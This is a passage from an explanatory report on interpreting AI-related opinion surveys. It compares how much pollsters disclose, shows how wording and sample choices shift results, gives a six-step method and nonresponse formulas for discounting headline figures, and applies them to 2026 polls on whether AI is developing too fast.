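| Likely voters, June 2026 (AI Policy Institute) | Yes | Part | Part | Cint Exchange | No | No | Yes | Yes | Tables |
| Likely voters, September 2026 (*Trump and AI*) | No | Part | Part | No | No | No | Yes | Part | Tables |
| US businesses, late 2025 (Census Bureau) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None used | About 200,000 | About 10% | Yes | Yes | Tables |
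| Organizations, 2024 (McKinsey) | Yes | Part | No | No | No | No | Yes | Part | Charts |

Research institutes and the Census Bureau disclose the most. McClain and colleagues name all 21 conferences behind Pew's list of experts, describe the failed first round of invitations, and report removing five members of the public from the data for careless answers. The Forecasting Research Institute describes its panel less exactly, so another team could not rebuild its list of "prominent" people without making its own judgments.

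Media polls usually give the sample size, dates, weighting variables and margin of error. CBS News (2026) lists all four for a May 2026 poll on AI. Some news organisations also vet outside polls before reporting them. *ABC News' polling methodology and standards* (Langer, 2025) describes how ABC News evaluates surveys for disclosure, validity, reliability and unbiased content.

Advocacy groups often publish their questions in full, with results by party, which is more than McKinsey does. They disclose less about where respondents came from and how carefully they answered. The AI Policy Institute states that it weighted respondents by whether they passed attention checks, but not what share failed. It also reports a margin of error of 4.2 percent for a sample of volunteers. AAPOR allows such a figure only with a detailed account of the model behind it, which the institute's statement doesn't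 include.

Consultancies disclose the least about the people who answered, so nobody outside McKinsey can judge whether its respondents resemble other managers.

### Good disclosure and misleading headlines

The Forecasting Research Institute published its full question in an appendix, but its summary misdescribed the 23 percent. AI Impacts has published nearly everything about its survey, yet news reports mentioned only extinction. The Census Bureau's economists explained the limits of their narrow question, but other researchers read the results as covering all business use of AI. The Future of Life Institute's president turned a 5 percent result into 95 percent, even though the institute had published a full breakdown of its poll.

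Disclosure made it possible to correct these errors. Yarrow Bouchard could compare the summary of the 23 percent figure with the appendix, and the institute corrected its text within weeks. Adamczewski could recalculate the AI authors' forecast because the raw answers were public. But someone has to check, and most people who repeat a headline figure never read the appendix.

A poorly documented figure can still be right. The anonymous September poll, for example, came fairly close to other polls on how Americans rate Trump's handling of AI. But when such a figure looks odd, readers can't find out why.

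### Which choices moved the figures most

The table lists some of the largest gaps from the eight cases. The ratio is the higher figure divided by the lower one.

| Choice | What changed | Lower figure | Higher figure | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a small probability | Extinction odds as "1 in X" with examples, or as a percentage | 1 in 15 million | 5% | 750,000 | 5 |
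| Group, for a small probability | Superforecasters or AI specialists on extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 3 |
| Group, for an opinion | Harvard undergraduates or a Harvard book-talk audience on making extinction risk a priority | 40% | 93% | 2.3 | 53 |
| Alternative offered | A ban on more powerful AI against guardrails, or against no regulation | 21% | 63% | 3 | 42 |
| Definition of use | AI in producing goods or services, or in any business function | 10% | 17% | 1.7 | 7 |
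| Sample source, for a rare belief | Pew's panel or an opt-in poll on Holocaust denial among under-30s | 3% | 20% | 7 | 17 |
| Sample source, for a broad opinion | AP-NORC's panel or YouGov's volunteers on whether AI is moving too fast | 64% | 65% | 1.0 | 1 |

The wording of small probabilities changed figures by far the most in relative terms. This matters most to someone who multiplies a probability by the harm a disaster would do, because the result changes by the same factor. Even if the effect on AI researchers were a thousand times smaller than in that one test of college graduates, it would still be a factor of 750, more than in any other row.

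A legislator counting supporters should care more about the gap in percentage points. On that measure, the choice of group changed the figures most, although the two Harvard surveys were also two years apart. The alternative offered in the question had nearly as large an effect, and that comparison is cleaner because the same poll asked both questions.

The definition of use made a smaller difference in the Census survey, though the European data suggest that a longer list of uses might increase it.

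The source of the sample mattered least for broad opinions. It mattered a great deal for rare beliefs and experiences and for young adults.

### Six steps for discounting a headline figure

A reader can check most AI survey figures in under an hour by following these steps in order. The order matters because the later arithmetic is pointless if the reader has misread the question.

1. Find the exact question, including the answer options and whatever came just before it. If the pollster hasn't published it, treat the figure as a rough sign of direction at most.
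2. Restate the figure as "of these people, asked this, so many chose that". Most exaggerations are obvious at this point, because "78 percent of organizations" turns back into 78 percent of McKinsey's respondents.
3. Check the frame and the response rate. Ask who could not have been invited, and whether people knew the subject when they decided whether to reply.
4. Work out how different the people who didn't answer would have to be. The worst-case bounds are usually too wide to help, so try a plausible gap as well.
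5. Look for a survey that asked about the same thing in different words, preferably one from a sponsor with the opposite interest.
6. If the figure is a forecast, ask whether this group has a record of accurate forecasts on similar questions. If it is an opinion, skip this step.

For a majority, two short formulas cover the fourth step:

estimated true share = share among respondents − (1 − response rate) × gap

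gap that would erase the majority = (share among respondents − 50) / (1 − response rate)

The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between respondents and nonrespondents. Pew's expert survey had a 12 percent response rate, and 56 percent of respondents were optimistic about AI. A gap of 7 points would erase that majority. At the same response rate, a majority of 80 percent would disappear only with a gap of 34 points, so the formulas show which majorities are fragile.

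### "Slow development but not stop it"

On September 18, 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a poll under a headline saying that "Americans want to slow development but not stop it". Three weeks later, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 percent of adults in an AP-NORC poll chose "too fast". The two headlines largely support each other, but only part of the CBS claim is solid.

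The CBS headline gives no percentage or answer options. If the poll asked a single question with options from speeding up to stopping, slowing down was a middle choice, which people with mixed feelings tend to pick. If it asked two separate questions, one person could support both a slowdown and a stop. The full tables that CBS News/YouGov (2026) published for their May poll should settle this.

AP-NORC asked the slightly different question of whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a slowdown, for example because of competition with China.

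Restated, the AP-NORC result is that 64 percent of the 2,140 adults questioned on September 24–28 thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. The CBS headline alone supports only the claim that, of the adults who answered, more wanted a slowdown than a stop.

AP-NORC drew its sample from AmeriSpeak, a probability panel, and reports a margin of error of 2.9 points. CBS News ran its May poll of 2,064 adults with YouGov, whose respondents are volunteers. If the September poll had the same design, it is good enough for a broad question like this one, but less reliable for the views of young adults.

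**The people who did not answer.** In July, AP-NORC had a cumulative response rate of 7.4 percent. Assuming a similar rate in September, the worst-case bounds run from 5 to 97 percent, which is no help. With a gap of 10 points the estimate is:

64 − 0.926 × 10 = 55 percent

The majority would disappear only if the gap exceeded 15 points (14 / 0.926). That is unlikely, because most of the missing people declined to join a general panel and never saw a question about AI.

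In 2026, several pollsters used other wordings to ask about the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey, and YouGov (2026) reports a poll that ended on June 1.

| Pollster | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
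| YouGov | May–June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, reported by the Associated Press | September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

Many people in the first two polls were unsure, yet the share choosing "too fast" was almost the same as in AP-NORC's. People without a firm view seem to move into "about right" or "too slow" when a pollster gives them less room to be unsure. A Fox News poll from early 2026 also fits, with six in ten voters choosing "too quickly" (Bevan, 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*). YouGov asked a similar question in early May and got 71 percent, six points higher than three weeks later, so a single poll could easily be several points off.

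Questions that force a trade-off give higher numbers. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 percent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23 percent wanted speed even if it led to mistakes. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach over developing AI rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Neither question seems to have had a middle option, and few people will choose mistakes over getting something right.

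The evidence for the "not stop" half is much weaker. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, voters preferred guardrails to a temporary ban but preferred the ban to no regulation. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. These shares add up to well over 100 percent, so more than a third of adults must have supported both. Many people evidently don't see slowing and stopping as alternatives. Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral question in 2023, and 51 percent still favored a pause on some AI research.

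**The record of accuracy.** The claim is about what Americans want, so their forecasting skill doesn't matter. It would matter if someone cited another CBS finding, that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, as evidence that this will happen.

Even after discounting, the surveys show that in 2026 about six or seven in ten American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and fewer than one in ten thought it was too slow. Most would probably choose strict rules over a halt if offered both, but it would be wrong to conclude that most oppose a pause.

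Results for subgroups are less consistent across polls. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a gap of 22 points, while YouGov found a gap of only 5 points around the start of June. The parties may have moved apart, since Trump has pushed back against slowing AI down, but the two samples also differ. The age pattern reverses between the two polls. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over, whereas in YouGov's poll adults under 45 were more likely than older ones to think the pace was about right. Other polls on AI showed the same split between random and volunteer samples, which is a good reason to trust AP-NORC's finding more.

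### Advice for forecasters

Forecasters should widen their ranges to cover the answers to every reasonable wording of a question. For the survey of AI authors, that means giving both the 2047 date for machines doing every task and the 2116 date for machines doing every job. A forecaster who uses only the earlier date is choosing one wording over the other, perhaps without noticing.

The range for small probabilities has to be much wider still, and averaging doesn't solve the problem. The ordinary average of 5 percent and 1 in 15 million is 2.5 percent. The geometric average, which many forecasters prefer for probabilities of very different sizes, is:

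√(0.05 × 1/15,000,000) = 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000

The two averages differ by a factor of more than 400, so the choice of method largely determines the result. A forecaster should therefore report them separately and rely on other arguments about the size of the risk.

An expert median is one input among several. For near-term capabilities, measured trends, such as the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, deserve at least as much weight. AI authors and the expert panel have recently tended to expect capabilities too late, so the median should also move earlier, while allowing for the chance that physical work takes much longer. Extinction forecasts can't be corrected this way because there is no track record.

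### Advice for policymakers

Policymakers mostly need to know what the public wants, and the direction of a survey result is a more reliable guide to that than the exact percentage. Every 2026 poll on the pace of AI found far more people choosing "too fast" than "too slow", but the exact share moved by as much as six points within a month.

Trends are also fairly reliable if the wording stays fixed. In Quinnipiac University polls (2026), the share of adults who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent between April 2025 and March 2026. The share who thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI rose from 73 to 76 percent. The margin of error on such a change is about 4.5 points, so only the rise on regulation is likely to be real, and it barely exceeds the margin. Longer series are better still, since Gallup (2026) found that attitudes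 cooled only after two years of improvement.

People who support an idea may not support a law to carry it out, because a law has costs, an agency to enforce it and people who lose out. Polls on AI rarely mention these. A Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* shows how much a cost can matter. In it, 37 percent of respondents favored a new data center in their area. Support fell by more than a third, to 23 percent, if the center would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50.

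Support for AI rules may be firmer than support for data centers. In the University of Maryland's survey, 79 percent still favored mandatory testing after reading a briefing that included five arguments against it. But a real campaign against a bill would be longer, louder and better funded. Before relying on a poll, a legislator should ask for a version of the question that includes the bill's main cost and its opponents' strongest argument.

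### When discounting becomes an excuse

Every survey has flaws, so anyone who dislikes a result can find a reason to dismiss it. The steps above could make this worse by giving them more flaws to choose from. Someone who thinks fears about AI are overblown can reject the AI authors' 5 percent estimate because only 15 percent of those surveyed replied. The same person may cite Pew's finding that most AI experts are optimistic, even though that survey had a response rate of 12 percent.

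Readers can avoid discounting only the results they dislike by deciding on the discount from the method alone, before looking at the result, and applying the same discount to surveys with similar methods whose results they like. A reader who rejects the survey of AI authors over nonresponse must also reject Pew's survey of experts. One who keeps both should allow for the same gap between respondents and nonrespondents in each. An opponent of regulation who distrusts the AI Policy Institute's volunteer respondents and question wording has to judge TechNet's 75 percent figure by the same standard.

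The discount should also be a number. People can use a low response rate to dismiss any result, but others can dispute a specific claim, such as that a gap of 9 points would move the median below 5 percent. A numerical discount also leaves an estimate that can inform a decision. If the risk would still be too large to ignore after a tenfold error in the AI authors' figure, the objection doesn't change the decision, even if it is sound.

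Correcting a survey figure can also weaken the case of the person correcting it. A skeptic who looked closely at the Census Bureau's old figure for business use of AI would have had to raise it, and one who checked the AI authors' forecast dates against events would have had to move them earlier.
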